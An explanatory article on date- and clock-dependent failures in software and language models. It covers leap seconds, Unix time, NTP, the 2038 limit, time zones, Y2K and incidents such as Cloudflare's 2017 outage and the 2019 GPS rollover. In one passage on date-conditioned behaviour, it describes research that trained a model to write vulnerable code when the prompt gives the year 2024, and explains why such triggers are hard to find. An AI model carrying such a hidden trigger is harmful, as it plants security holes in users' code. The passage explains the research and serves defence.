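# Date, clock and calendar dependent failures in software and language models

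## How software and language models learn the date

A date-dependent failure is a fault that appears in unchanged software because the date or time has changed. A program that ran correctly yesterday can crash or return a wrong answer today because the current time is one of its inputs. That input is different on every run, and some of its values come up so rarely that no one tested them before release. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related weakness with a different cause. They have no clock and must work out the date from text.

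Ordinary software gets the date in several stages, and failures occur at every one. The computer keeps time with a counter, which it sets over a network from atomic clocks in national laboratories. Software then converts the count to local time for display, using a table of time zone rules set by governments.

### Atomic time and UTC

Since 1967 the second has been defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation corresponding to one particular transition in a caesium atom. A standard day is 86,400 of these seconds. International Atomic Time (TAI) is a continuous timescale, calculated as a weighted average of readings from more than 450 atomic clocks in over 80 laboratories.

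Over the last 20 years, the average solar day has been about 0.6 milliseconds longer than 24 hours, according to Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026). At that rate, atomic clocks gain a full second on the Earth in roughly four and a half years, and without correction they would eventually show noon at sunrise.

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's civil time standard, is a compromise between the two. It ticks at the same rate as TAI, but from 1972 timekeepers held it within 0.9 seconds of the Earth's rotation by adding an occasional leap second at the end of June or December. Dickinson (2026) counts 27 of them in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*. The last came at the end of 31 December 2016, when UTC went from 23:59:59 to 23:59:60 and then to 00:00:00. The rules also allowed timekeepers to remove a second, but they never did.

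Leap seconds were awkward for programmers because, unlike leap years, they follow no formula. A developer can write the leap year rule once and expect it to hold for centuries, but leap seconds depend on the Earth's rotation, which is irregular. Large earthquakes and melting glaciers can alter it, and between 2021 and 2025 the average day was shorter than 24 hours. The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service measured the rotation and announced each leap second about five months ahead, as Explaining Science describes. Software had to receive the announcement to handle the leap second correctly.

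This arrangement will end on 20 May 2027, when UTC will start to run continuously. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the treaty body that governs units of measurement, voted for the change on 15 October 2026. The permitted gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation will rise from 0.9 seconds to an hour, and a gap that large should take thousands of years to build up. Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) attributes the decision to the growing dependence of transport, energy and telecommunications on uninterrupted time. Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026) also lists the risk of a first negative leap second, which the recent short days had raised. Almost no production software has had to skip a second, so it is hard to say how much would have coped.

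### Unix time

Most computers store the time as a single number. Unix time, which began with the Unix operating system and is now used far beyond it, is a count of seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970, leaving out leap seconds. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires this omission. *New definition of "Seconds Since the Epoch" in POSIX* gives the wording as "each and every day shall be accounted for by exactly 86400 seconds".

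The rule makes calendar arithmetic easy because it requires no table of leap seconds. From the start of 1970 to the start of 2010 there are 40 years of 365 days plus 10 leap days, or 14,610 days. Multiplying by 86,400 gives 1,262,304,000, the Unix time at midnight on 1 January 2010.

Unix time has no separate number for a leap second, 23:59:60. On the night of the most recent one, 23:59:59 was 1,483,228,799 and the following midnight was 1,483,228,800, although two seconds passed between them. Most computers handled the extra second by setting the clock back and repeating 23:59:59. Subtracting a Unix time in early 1972 from one today also gives an answer 27 seconds shorter than the time that really passed, which is harmless in a payroll system but not in satellite tracking.

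### Synchronisation, and the two clocks in every computer

The quartz oscillator in a computer drifts, so the machine has to correct itself against a better clock. The usual method is the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which Mills, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Network Time Protocol Version 4*, specify in its current form, with a potential accuracy of tens of microseconds. The computer sends a request to a time server and notes its own time of sending, T1. The server notes when the request arrived, T2, and when its reply left, T3. The computer notes when the reply came back, T4. The error of the local clock is then

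offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2.

Suppose the local clock is 40 milliseconds slow and the network takes 10 milliseconds each way. If the computer sends its request when its clock reads 100 (T1), the server's clock reads 150 when the request arrives and 152 when the server replies. The computer's clock reads 122 when the reply arrives. The formula gives (50 + 30) / 2 = 40, which is the correct offset. It works because the two network delays cancel, which they do only if they are equal. If one direction is slower, the result contains an error that cannot be detected from these four numbers.

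Once the computer has found the offset, it can run its clock slightly fast or slow until the error is gone, or jump straight to the right time. A backward jump is harmless to someone who only wants to know the time, but it gives the wrong result for any elapsed time being measured. *Proposal*, a design document for the programming language Go, gives a leap-second example in which the clock reads 23:59:59.995 and then, ten milliseconds later, 23:59:59.005. A program that subtracts the first reading from the second gets −990 milliseconds instead of 10.

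Operating systems provide two clocks. The wall clock gives the current date and time, and can move forwards or backwards when an administrator or NTP corrects it. The monotonic clock never runs backwards, and its readings are useful only for measuring intervals. *Package time*, part of Go's documentation, assigns the two clocks different jobs: a program should read the wall clock to find out what time it is, and the monotonic clock to find out how long something took. Go now stores both readings in each timestamp and uses the monotonic one for subtractions and comparisons, so programmers don't have to remember which clock to use.

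On Linux, according to Arch Linux's *clock_getres(2)*, the monotonic clock counts from the moment the machine started, so a reading is meaningless on another computer or after a restart. The clock also stops while the machine sleeps. If a laptop sleeps for eight hours during a one-hour countdown, the countdown resumes where it left off. Linux has a third clock that includes time spent asleep. Programmers who choose between these clocks are deciding whether elapsed time should include sleep, and many don't notice that they are making that decision.

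### The largest number a clock can hold

For decades, systems normally stored Unix time as a signed 32-bit integer, a number that occupies 32 binary digits and can be positive or negative. Thirty-two binary digits have 2³² possible patterns, about 4.29 billion. Half of these represent negative numbers and one represents zero, so the largest possible value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

Counted in seconds from 1970, that maximum falls at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later the value no longer fits. On much hardware it wraps round to the lowest number available, −2,147,483,648, which a program reading it as a date interprets as 13 December 1901. Engineers call such a moment a rollover. According to Arch Linux, a program with 32-bit time on a 64-bit Linux system may instead get an error when it requests the time from 03:14:08 onwards. What the program does next depends on whether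 its author wrote code to handle that error.

Moving to 64 bits puts the limit about 292 billion years away, but programmers have to make the change everywhere the number is used, including file formats, database columns and devices that nobody plans to update. The 32-bit limit also causes failures before 2038, because software handles future dates. A program that calculated the end of a 25-year mortgage reached the limit in 2013. Any system that counts time from a fixed starting point in a fixed amount of storage has a last moment it can represent, and other systems use different starting points and storage sizes from 1970 and 32 bits.

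### Local time

Civil time in a place is UTC plus an offset. The offset depends on the date as well as the place, because of daylight saving time and because governments change the rules. Somebody has to read the legislation to learn what the offset will be in Edmonton next winter, because no physical measurement can determine it.

Volunteers maintain the time-zone database, also known as tz, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes. It groups places whose clocks have agreed since 1970 and gives each group a name such as America/Denver. America/Phoenix is a separate entry because Phoenix has no daylight saving. Each entry holds the known clock changes of the past and the expected rules for the future. To show a local time, software takes the UTC value, looks up the offset in force at that instant, and adds it. IANA lists Android, iOS and the database program MySQL among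 the users of tz. ICANN (2023), the organisation responsible for IANA, says that billions of devices change their clocks automatically.

A time zone lookup returns the best available record for past times and a forecast for future ones. IANA's *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data* gives the example of a meeting at 13:00 in Dublin next 1 October. Ireland is then on summer time, an hour ahead of UTC, so a calendar program may store the meeting as 12:00 UTC. If Ireland abolishes summer time before the meeting, the program will convert the stored value to 12:00 in Dublin and show the meeting an hour early. A program that stored "13:00, Dublin" would still show the correct time. The common advice to store everything in UTC therefore works for past events but is poor advice for appointments.

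Such changes are routine. IANA (2026) issued release 2026c in July, chiefly because Alberta had decided to stay permanently six hours behind UTC, with the first practical effect on 1 November. The same release covered Morocco's return to UTC in September. A computer running Ubuntu without the update would keep applying the old rules (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026), so in Alberta its clock would be one hour slow from 1 November.

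Time zone updates also have to work with the software that processes them. British Columbia's move to permanent UTC−7 took legal effect on 9 March 2026, but IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) deliberately dates it to 1 November. This is a temporary workaround for limitations in CLDR and ICU, two Unicode packages that many programs rely on for dates. The province was already at UTC−7 for the summer, so the displayed hour was correct either way.

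### A language model has no clock

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It adds one of these to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses the text so far and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training. The current time is not an input, so the same weights run on the same text in 2026 and in 2036 will produce the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

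This makes a model safer in one respect than a program that reads the wall clock, because the passing of midnight cannot by itself trigger a failure. The date can affect the model's output only if it reaches the model, which can happen in three ways.

The first source from which a language model can learn the date is its training data. Developers train a model on a very large collection of text, and the training cutoff is the date after which that collection contains little or nothing. The model can form a rough estimate of the current date from this text, but the estimate reflects the cutoff. Developers release the model months later, and people use it for a year or more after that, so a guess based on training alone tends to be too early.

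Text in the prompt can correct the guess. The system prompt, which the developer or provider places before the user's message, often includes today's date. If it doesn't, the prompt may still contain clues, such as a dated email or a mention of a recent election. But a program that calls a model directly may send no date, and a conversation that stays open for a week may still carry the date from its first day. A date without a time zone is also ambiguous, because late in the evening on 1 November in Vancouver, it is already 2 November in UTC.

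The model can also get the date from a tool, an outside program that it calls by writing a request in a set format. The tool might read the computer's wall clock or search the web, and its result is added to the prompt as text. This is the most reliable of the three sources, provided that the developer has supplied such a tool and the model calls it instead of giving a year without checking.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights and behaviour. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. Researchers can examine them for traces of information that the output does not show, such as the year the model has inferred.

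### Three kinds of failure

Date-related failures differ in what causes them and in how to find them.

In *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, Graham-Cumming traces a partial outage at the internet company Cloudflare to code that calculated a negative duration during the last leap second. When code mishandles a date, the fault sits in particular lines, and engineers can often reproduce it by setting a test machine's clock to the time that triggers it.

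A language model can reason wrongly about dates, for example by getting the current year wrong or miscounting the days between two dates. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 kept giving the year as 2024 in its replies to a user. Because questions about dates like these have right answers, a test needs only the questions and an answer key.

A model's behaviour can also change with the date it is given or infers, which is called date-conditioned behaviour. Researchers have deliberately trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The year was the trigger, the feature of the input that switches on the hidden behaviour, and the model had to read it correctly for the trigger to work. Better date reasoning therefore does not protect against this kind of failure and may make it happen more consistently.

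Some date-conditioned behaviour is desirable. For example, a model given evidence that it is two years past its training cutoff should be more cautious about naming the current prime minister. But it is hard to distinguish such caution from harmful date-conditioned behaviour. A programmer can search ordinary code for the line that compares today's date with a stored one, but a model's weights contain no such line. An investigator instead has to vary the date and compare the answers, or look for the difference in the activations.

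## Incidents caused by leap seconds

Because Unix time has no number for 23:59:60, most computers counted through the last leap second, at the end of 2016, like this:

| Real seconds elapsed | UTC | Unix time on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23:59:58 | 1,483,228,798 |
| 1 | 23:59:59 | 1,483,228,799 |
| 2 | 23:59:60 | 1,483,228,799 |
| 3 | 00:00:00 | 1,483,228,800 |

A program that reads the clock in whole seconds gets the same number for two seconds in a row. If it reads fractions of a second, the values climb to 1,483,228,799.999, drop to 1,483,228,799.000 and climb again, so each value in that range refers to two different moments. If a shop's database records an order at 23:59:59.8 and its cancellation at 23:59:60.1, the stored times end in 799.8 and 799.1, and a program that sorts the records by time will put the cancellation first.

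The formula in the POSIX standard gives the leap second, 23:59:60, the same number as the following midnight. It converts the hours, minutes and seconds of UTC into seconds since the start of the day, and 23 × 3,600 + 59 × 60 + 60 = 86,400. During the leap second, a computer that repeats 23:59:59 instead is therefore one second behind a computer that follows the formula.

Subtracting one clock reading from another causes worse problems. Suppose a program sends a request at 23:59:59.9. A tenth of a second later, the clock steps back to 23:59:59.0, and a tenth of a second after that, the reply arrives at 23:59:59.1. The reply took 0.2 seconds, but the program calculates 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 seconds. Any duration that spans the step is measured as one second too short. A 30-second download appears to take 29 seconds, which nobody is likely to notice, but an operation that takes less than a second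 appears to finish before it began.

### Cloudflare, 1 January 2017

Cloudflare answers DNS queries for its customers' websites by turning a site's name into the numerical address of a server. Some customers give Cloudflare that address, while others give a second name, in a CNAME record, which Cloudflare then has to look up. Its software, RRDNS, passes the lookup to one of several resolvers, programs that find addresses, and is more likely to choose those that have been answering fastest.

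Graham-Cumming traces the outage to RRDNS, which timed each lookup by reading the wall clock before and after it. The resolvers usually answered in a few milliseconds, so a lookup in progress when the clock stepped back seemed to take about minus one second. RRDNS combined many measurements into a smoothed response time for each resolver, and it took a few bad readings to push that value below zero.

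RRDNS then used these values to make a weighted random choice of resolver. It used the Go function rand.Int63n, which returns a random whole number between zero and a limit. No such number exists when the limit is negative, so the function panics, which is Go's term for abandoning the current work with an error. RRDNS caught the panic and kept running, but the lookup had failed and the visitor got no address.

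The clock stepped back only once, but the failures continued for hours. RRDNS panicked while choosing a resolver, before contacting one, so it probably could not collect the new measurements that would have brought the value back above zero.

The failures began at 00:00 UTC. Engineers learned of them at 00:10 and confirmed the problem at 00:34. They had a fix on one machine by 00:55 and in the worst-hit data centre by 01:23, and were rolling it out to all the others by 01:48. The last effects ended at 06:45. At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare and less than 1% of web requests had errors. Only a small number of machines in its 102 data centres failed, perhaps because few had enough lookups in progress when the clock stepped.

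According to The Register's *How the NYE leap second tripped up Cloudflare*, Cloudflare's engineers fixed the bug by changing one character, so that the code checked whether a value called rttMAX was less than or equal to zero instead of only equal to zero. When the test succeeded, RRDNS discarded its records of the resolvers' speed and started measuring again. The engineers also restarted the RRDNS servers to prevent a recurrence.

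Graham-Cumming told The Register that the mistake was Cloudflare's, because its programmers had not planned for a negative difference. But the mistake was easy to make in Go, which had no monotonic clock available to programmers at the time. Go's developers were already discussing this gap. Go 1.9, released in August 2017, added a monotonic reading to ordinary timestamps, so the subtraction that went wrong at Cloudflare now gives the right duration without a change to the code.

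### Linux, 30 June 2012

The leap second of June 2012 did far more damage. *leap second 2012* (2012), a blog post from the following day, lists Reddit, LinkedIn, Gawker Media and the Pirate Bay among the sites that went down. 许 (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, adds that it disrupted the booking system of the Australian airline Qantas and stranded passengers. Kaplan (2012), in *Please Look before you Leap a second (take down your servers edition)*, quotes a news report that Amadeus, a company that runs airline booking systems, blamed its own outage on a leap-second bug in Linux.

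The 2012 fault was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas Cloudflare's was in the company's own program. The kernel fault disabled programs that had nothing wrong with them. By the evening of 1 July, the kernel developer Stultz (2012) had posted a diagnosis in *Potential fix for leapsecond caused futex issue*.

The kernel's timer code is separate from its timekeeping code and has its own copy of the offset used to calculate wall-clock time. Whenever the clock changes, the kernel is supposed to call clock_was_set() to update that copy. On 30 June the kernel set the clock back for the leap second but did not call the function, which left the timer code one second ahead.

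Suppose the clock reads 100.0 seconds but the timer code is using 101.0. If a program asks to sleep for half a second, the kernel sets a timer for 100.5. This is earlier than 101.0, so the timer expires at once. The same happens to every sleep of less than a second that depends on the wall clock. A program that asks to sleep for ten seconds sleeps for nine, which rarely matters.

Many large programs rely on short sleeps. They run several threads, or strands of work, side by side, and a thread with nothing to do waits for a signal from another. On Linux it typically waits using a mechanism called a futex, often with a time limit. When the limit expires, the thread checks for work and goes back to waiting. Because the timers were expiring immediately, threads repeated this loop as fast as the processor allowed, and servers that had been nearly idle suddenly ran at full load. Stultz names the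 MySQL database, Java, the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird email program as the software usually affected.

Restarting the affected program did not help, because the wrong offset was in the kernel and a new copy of the program met the same timers. Administrators found a stranger remedy, a command that read the current time and set the clock to it:

date -s "`date`"

The command barely changes the time, but setting the clock by hand makes the kernel call clock_was_set(), which corrected the timer code's copy.

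The call may have been missing because of an earlier fix. Ceuleers (2012) asked on the kernel mailing list whether the cause was a July 2007 change titled "NTP: remove clock_was_set() call to prevent deadlock". In a deadlock, parts of a program wait for each other forever. If that change was to blame, the fault had been in the kernel for five years, including during the leap second at the end of 2008. Stultz's patch restored the call but delayed it until the kernel had released its timekeeping lock, presumably to avoid bringing back the deadlock.

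The diagnosis is well supported. Stultz triggered a leap second on a test machine, reproduced the surge in load with Thunderbird, and found that the patch prevented it. However, the diagnosis does not explain every failure that night. Some users reported machines that froze completely at or just before the leap second, which Stultz could not reproduce and did not expect his patch to fix.

### Leap smearing

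After its outage, Cloudflare planned to adopt leap smearing, a method Google already used. A smeared clock runs slightly slow for many hours until it has absorbed the extra second, so it never shows 23:59:60 or steps back.

During a 24-hour smear, the clock counts 86,400 seconds while 86,401 pass, so each of its seconds lasts about 11.6 microseconds too long. An uncorrected quartz oscillator can easily be that inaccurate. For the request that took 0.2 seconds and measured −0.8 on a stepped clock, a smeared clock would get the duration wrong by about two microseconds.

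The disadvantage of smearing is that it makes clocks deliberately wrong. If the smear runs from noon to noon UTC, a smeared clock is half a second behind UTC just before the leap second and half a second ahead just after it. This does no harm in a company whose machines all smear together, but it causes problems when smeared and unsmeared machines exchange times. Suppose an unsmeared server sends a message at 23:59:59.90 and a smeared server receives it 20 milliseconds later. The receiver's clock reads about 23:59:59.42, so the message seems to have arrived 0.48 seconds before it was sent, which is another negative duration.

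A related problem occurs when a computer uses some time servers that smear leap seconds and some that don't. Computers that use NTP usually compare the times from several servers. Smeared and unsmeared times can differ by up to half a second, and an ordinary NTP reply doesn't indicate which kind it contains. The computer may reject good servers, or switch from one group to the other, making its clock jump by half a second. Administrators therefore have to use only one kind of server, and even smeared servers give different times if their operators chose different hours for the smear.

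Other organisations avoided leap seconds by not using UTC. Satellite navigation systems, apart from Russia's GLONASS, keep their own time without leap seconds, and some users that need a continuous timescale, for example in telecommunications, use GPS time. These timescales differ from UTC and from one another by whole seconds (Dimarcq and Tavella, 2025, *Report from the CCTF*). Dimarcq and Tavella work with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which calculates UTC, and their slides present the shift towards other timescales as a threat to UTC.

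### Ending leap seconds before a negative one

In November 2022, the General Conference on Weights and Measures resolved that the largest permitted gap between UTC and UT1, the timescale that follows the Earth's rotation, "will be increased in, or before, 2035". It asked for a new limit that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century, but did not set one. In 2023, the World Radiocommunication Conference, which governs radio time signals, endorsed the plan and favoured a limit of more than 100 seconds, starting around 2035.

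The main options were 100 seconds, which Dimarcq and Tavella expected to last about a century, and an hour, which they expected to last about a thousand years. In *国际计量局通过决议*, 钟 (2026) reports an expert estimate of more than 3,000 years for the hour. A gap of an hour would not be unprecedented, since time zones and daylight saving already put clocks in some places up to two hours away from the sun.

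A negative leap second then became a real possibility, and the timetable changed. It would take UTC from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00. Unix time would skip a number, so a reply that took 0.2 seconds across the gap would appear to take 1.2 seconds. Durations would not come out negative, as they can with a positive leap second, but time limits could expire early, and a task set for exactly 23:59:59 might never start. According to BIPM's *Latest Updates from 2025 CCTF Meeting* (2025), the larger worry is that some synchronisation systems might apply the change wrongly, ignore it or crash. A machine that ignored it would be a second behind machines that applied it correctly.

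At a March 2025 workshop held by BIPM and the International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS), experts put the probability of a negative leap second before 2035 at 25–30%, and that of an ordinary positive one slightly higher. Forecasts by individual researchers varied more. Dimarcq and Tavella cite a forecast of a negative leap second by 2029, and a 2022 paper in which Zotov and colleagues considered reliable long-term prediction impossible.

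Timekeepers then asked users whether they could accept such odds. According to Tavella, quoted in *International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second* (Gometz, 2026), the users answered, "No, even 10 percent risk is too much." EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes, found no evidence that commercial equipment was fully ready. Dimarcq and Tavella's summary puts the cost of preventive work at "hundreds of billions" but gives no currency or calculation. These are the opinions of people who would have had to deal with the consequences, and hardly anyone had test results to compare them with. But full testing was impossible and leap seconds were announced at short notice, so it is understandable that they wanted the rule abolished.

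The draft resolution that Dimarcq and Tavella presented in October 2025 already set the new limit at an hour but left open whether the change would come in 2027 or 2028. In March 2026 the CIPM (2026), the committee that supervises BIPM, chose 20 May 2027, and the General Conference adopted the resolution that October.

The Earth's rotation has meanwhile moved away from requiring a negative leap second, which would keep UT1 from getting more than 0.9 seconds ahead of UTC. According to IERS, UT1 was ahead by 39.8 milliseconds on 19 April 2026, 11.1 milliseconds on 17 July and 0.2 milliseconds on 8 September. Over those 142 days, the average day was about 0.28 milliseconds longer than 24 hours. If that rate continued, UT1 would fall 0.9 seconds behind UTC in roughly nine years, and the old rules would require a positive leap second. However, the Earth's rotation is irregular, and a five-month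 trend could reverse.

*Bulletin C number 72* (Bizouard, 2026), the latest IERS announcement, rules out a leap second at the end of December 2026. The next regular date would be the end of June 2027, about six weeks after the new rule takes effect. The leap second of 2016 will therefore almost certainly remain the last, and no negative leap second will occur unless a future conference restores the old system.

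Ending leap seconds removes one cause of backward clock steps. An administrator or an NTP correction can still set a wall clock back, and a program with Cloudflare's bug would then fail in the same way. Without leap seconds, the gap between UTC and UT1 will also grow, and it could eventually exceed what GPS satellites can broadcast. The field for it holds at most 63 seconds either way, or 127 in the modernised signal. Dimarcq and Tavella are confident that operators will enlarge the fields in time.

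### What incident reports can and cannot establish

A good incident report can establish how a failure happened. Graham-Cumming published the faulty code, and anyone can check his explanation by setting a clock back while the code runs. Stultz deliberately triggered the failure and then stopped it. The reports on Amadeus are much weaker evidence because they rely on a spokesperson's statement, with no supporting logs or code.

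These accounts cannot show how common such failures are. Companies choose whether to publish, and those that had no problems have nothing to report, so the accounts can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Cloudflare's 0.2% is a share of its own queries at the worst moment and should not be applied to other companies. *leap second 2012* opens by claiming that the leap second "killed half the Internet", which describes how it felt the next morning rather than a count of failures.

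Public reports of leap-second faults are biased in both directions. Failures at famous sites get attention, which makes the faults seem more frequent than they are. But smaller errors, such as two log entries in the wrong order or a bill that is a second short, cause no outage and so go unreported. Estimating a rate requires choosing a set of systems beforehand and checking all of them, as researchers did with public time servers during the 2016 leap second.

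## Year rollovers and counters that run out

Leap seconds were hard to plan for because nobody knew their dates more than a few months ahead. Other clock failures have dates that anyone can calculate decades in advance. They happen when a program stores the date in a field too small for some of the dates it will meet. If the field counts upwards from a starting date, the first moment it cannot hold is

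starting date + (number of values × unit of counting).

| Field | Counts from | Room to count | First moment that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit year | 1900 | 100 years | 1 January 2000 |
| GPS week number, 10 bits | 6 January 1980 | 1,024 weeks | 22 August 1999 (GPS time) |
| NTP seconds, 32 bits | 1 January 1900 | 4,294,967,296 seconds | 06:28:16 UTC, 7 February 2036 |
| Unix time, signed 32 bits | 1 January 1970 | 2,147,483,648 seconds | 03:14:08 UTC, 19 January 2038 |

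When a counter runs out, it may wrap round to its lowest value, stay at its highest, or cause an error that stops the program.

### Two-digit years

Memory was expensive when businesses began using computers in the 1950s, so programmers saved two characters per date by writing 1965 as 65. *An Inventory of UTC Dependencies for IRAF* (2011), a paper on timekeeping in astronomy software, describes the flaw in this format as an implicit assumption that every date falls in the 20th century. *Forward to the Past* (Umbelino, 2026) credits the programmer Bob Bemer with identifying the problem in 1958.

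A program that subtracts two-digit years calculates the age of a person born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 and 00 − 65 = −65 a year later. If it drops the minus sign, it records the person's age as 65 and may treat them as eligible for a pension. Sorting by two-digit year also fails, because 00 comes before 99 and the newest records end up among the oldest.

The problem appeared early in programs that handled future dates. According to Umbelino, brokerages began substantial repairs in the 1980s because of bond maturity dates, and by 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had spent over $20 million and hired 100 programmers. Umbelino puts the worldwide cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no source or breakdown.

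Most critical systems kept working when the year changed to 2000. The failures listed by Kaspersky, a security company, include payment terminals and public transport turnstiles that stopped working, a heating system that shut down, and a hospital's bone marrow analyser. Hackaday's *The Epochalypse* (2025) has a photograph of a sign at an engineering school in Nantes that still showed the wrong date on 3 January. At least one fault, in an old version of Unix for PDP-11 minicomputers, stayed hidden until 2026, when Posch reported it in *The Y2K Bug In BSD 2.11 That Survived 2000*.

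Because so little broke, people still argue about whether the work was necessary. Adamson (2023) subtitled *Y2K Explained* "The Technological Crisis That Never Was". In Slovenia, a senior official lost his job after being accused of exaggerating the danger. The sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy, which prepared late and spent little, also had few serious problems. But Italian companies used much of the same packaged software as everyone else, which the suppliers had already repaired for all their customers. Posch credits the engineers for how few failures there were, while Blythman, in *The Y2K38 Bug and other time gremlins*, gives them only part of the credit.

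Nobody can say what would have happened without the year 2000 repairs, because few organisations left an important system unrepaired. The systems that people overlooked tended to be minor, so their failures are poor evidence of what would have happened at banks or power stations. Some repairs were plainly necessary, such as those to programs that would have calculated a person's age as −65. It is much less clear how much of the money went to programs like that and how much went to equipment that would have carried on working anyway.

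### Repairs that ran out in 2020

The thorough repair was to store years as four digits, which *An Inventory of UTC Dependencies for IRAF* notes will last until the year 10,000. It meant changing every file and every program that read the file. Many programmers chose an easier repair, windowing, which leaves the two-digit years in place and changes how the program reads them.

The programmer picks a pivot, say 20, and the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This works until 1 January 2020, when the program reads the new year as 1920. Some programmers avoided this by moving the pivot forward every year, while others presumably expected the software to be replaced before then.

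On 1 January 2020, parking meters across New York City refused payment cards, and thousands of Polish-made cash registers could not print receipts. Press reports blamed windowing, which is plausible, but the city said the meters' payment software had an end date of 1 January 2020 that the supplier had not extended. Windowing and an expiry date in a settings file would cause the same failure on the same day, and they are hard to tell apart without the code.

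The cause is clearer for Splunk, a program that searches computer logs. Its patterns for recognising two-digit years stopped at 19, and the company issued a patch shortly before 2020 began. Splunk dates from 2003, so its programmers had made a new mistake of the same kind rather than inherited a repair from 2000.

### Microsoft Exchange, 1 January 2022

Exchange is an email server program that many companies run on their own machines. It scans messages for malware using a signature file, which Microsoft updates often. Each file's version number was its date, with two digits each for the year, month and day, followed by a four-digit serial number, so the first file of 2022 was number 2201010001.

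Exchange tried to store the version number as a signed 32-bit integer, which has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The highest possible version number for 2021, on 31 December, was 2,112,319,999, so all of that year's numbers fitted, but every number for 2022 was too large.

The malware scanner crashed while checking the version, and email piled up in the queues. Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* reproduces the error from the server's log: "Can't convert '2201010001' to long." In Microsoft's C and C++ compilers, a "long" is a 32-bit integer, which is too small to hold that number. Commercial Integrator, relaying an analysis by the news site BleepingComputer, gives the same explanation, but the log entry is better evidence because the failing program wrote it at the time.

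Administrators had to apply the fix themselves. Microsoft stayed under the limit by numbering the replacement file 2112330001, which would be 33 December 2021 as a date. An unsigned 32-bit integer, which has no negative values and goes up to 4,294,967,295, would have kept the original numbering working until the end of 2042.

The number that overflowed in Exchange was a version label, which a programmer checking the code for date problems could easily have missed. Exchange did not miscalculate any date, and the servers' clocks were right.

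### The GPS week number

GPS satellites broadcast the time as a week number and the number of seconds since that week began. The main civil signal uses 10 bits for the week number, so it counts from 0 to 1,023 and then returns to 0. This happens every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years.

The first cycle of the GPS week number began on 6 January 1980 and ended at 23:59:47 UTC on 21 August 1999, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *GPS Week Number Rollover*. The second ended at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April 2019, according to a page of the same title on the US government's GPS website. Both cycles ended at midnight GPS time. The UTC times differ by five seconds because UTC gained five leap seconds between those dates, which GPS time leaves out.

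The satellites are meant to do this, and the receiver has to work out the real week:

real week = broadcast week + 1,024 × number of completed cycles.

The old signal does not include the number of completed cycles. Manufacturers commonly solve this with a form of windowing. They store a reference week in the receiver's firmware, its built-in software, and the receiver assumes that the current week is no earlier. Suppose the reference is week 1,500, which began on 5 October 2008. The receiver treats broadcast weeks 476 to 1,023 as real weeks 1,500 to 2,047, and weeks 0 to 475 as 2,048 to 2,523. It therefore handles the April 2019 rollover correctly. On 21 May 2028 the satellites will broadcast 476 again, and the receiver will give the date as 5 October 2008.

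Each receiver model can therefore have its own rollover date, which its owner cannot easily find out. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Safety bulletin 13 GPS week number rollover* (2019) warned ship operators that some products would roll over on dates other than 6 April.

Software that processes GPS time can also fail on dates when the satellites' week counter does not roll over. The US government's page warned that on 24 October 2021 a bug in older versions of GPSD, a program that reads GPS receivers, might set computers back to March 2002. That day was exactly 1,024 weeks after 10 March 2002. The satellites were then broadcasting week 133, far from a rollover.

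Newer GPS signals count weeks with 13 binary digits, enough for 8,192 weeks, and will not roll over until 2137. Receivers that use only the old signal will have their next rollover on 20 November 2038.

### New York's wireless network, April 2019

The best-documented failure of the 2019 rollover was in NYCWiN, a wireless data network for New York's police, fire and other departments. The city commissioned Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which describes how it happened. The network's radio sites needed closely synchronised clocks to work together and got the time from GPS receivers. When the week number rolled over, the control centre began receiving alerts that sites had lost their GPS lock. The sites kept running on stored time and position data, but as that data expired they drifted out of sync and went down one by one during the night.

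The city did not fully restore the network until 17 April, 11 days later. About ten agencies lost service. Fox 5 NY's *Wireless network outage affected traffic lights, NYPD license plate readers* reports that the outage affected thousands of traffic lights and dozens of plate readers. According to press reports collected in a mailing-list message, *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7*, the city had lost the ability to program the lights remotely, which is less serious than the lights going out.

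A firmware update that would have prevented the outage was already available to buy. Installing it meant sending someone to every site, and the contractor, Northrop Grumman, did not raise the matter with the city. The Department of Homeland Security had published a warning in April 2018. Old equipment that is due for replacement gets little attention, and the city had been trying to close this network. In January 2016 it had asked agencies to leave by June 2019, two months after the rollover.

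Gartner relied on documents and 51 interviews and did no forensic testing, so the technical account is second-hand. The timing and the existence of a specific fix still make the rollover a convincing cause. The argument about 2000 lacks an example of a fairly important system that nobody repaired, and this outage provides one.

The damage elsewhere was limited. Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* (2019) mentions "a handful of other systems", and the reposted version mentions Australian weather balloons and aircraft. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, said beforehand that aviation receivers built to its standards should not have problems. The GPS website reports that many poorly designed devices malfunctioned on the day and others malfunctioned months before or after, but it gives no count.

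### The NTP rollover of 2036

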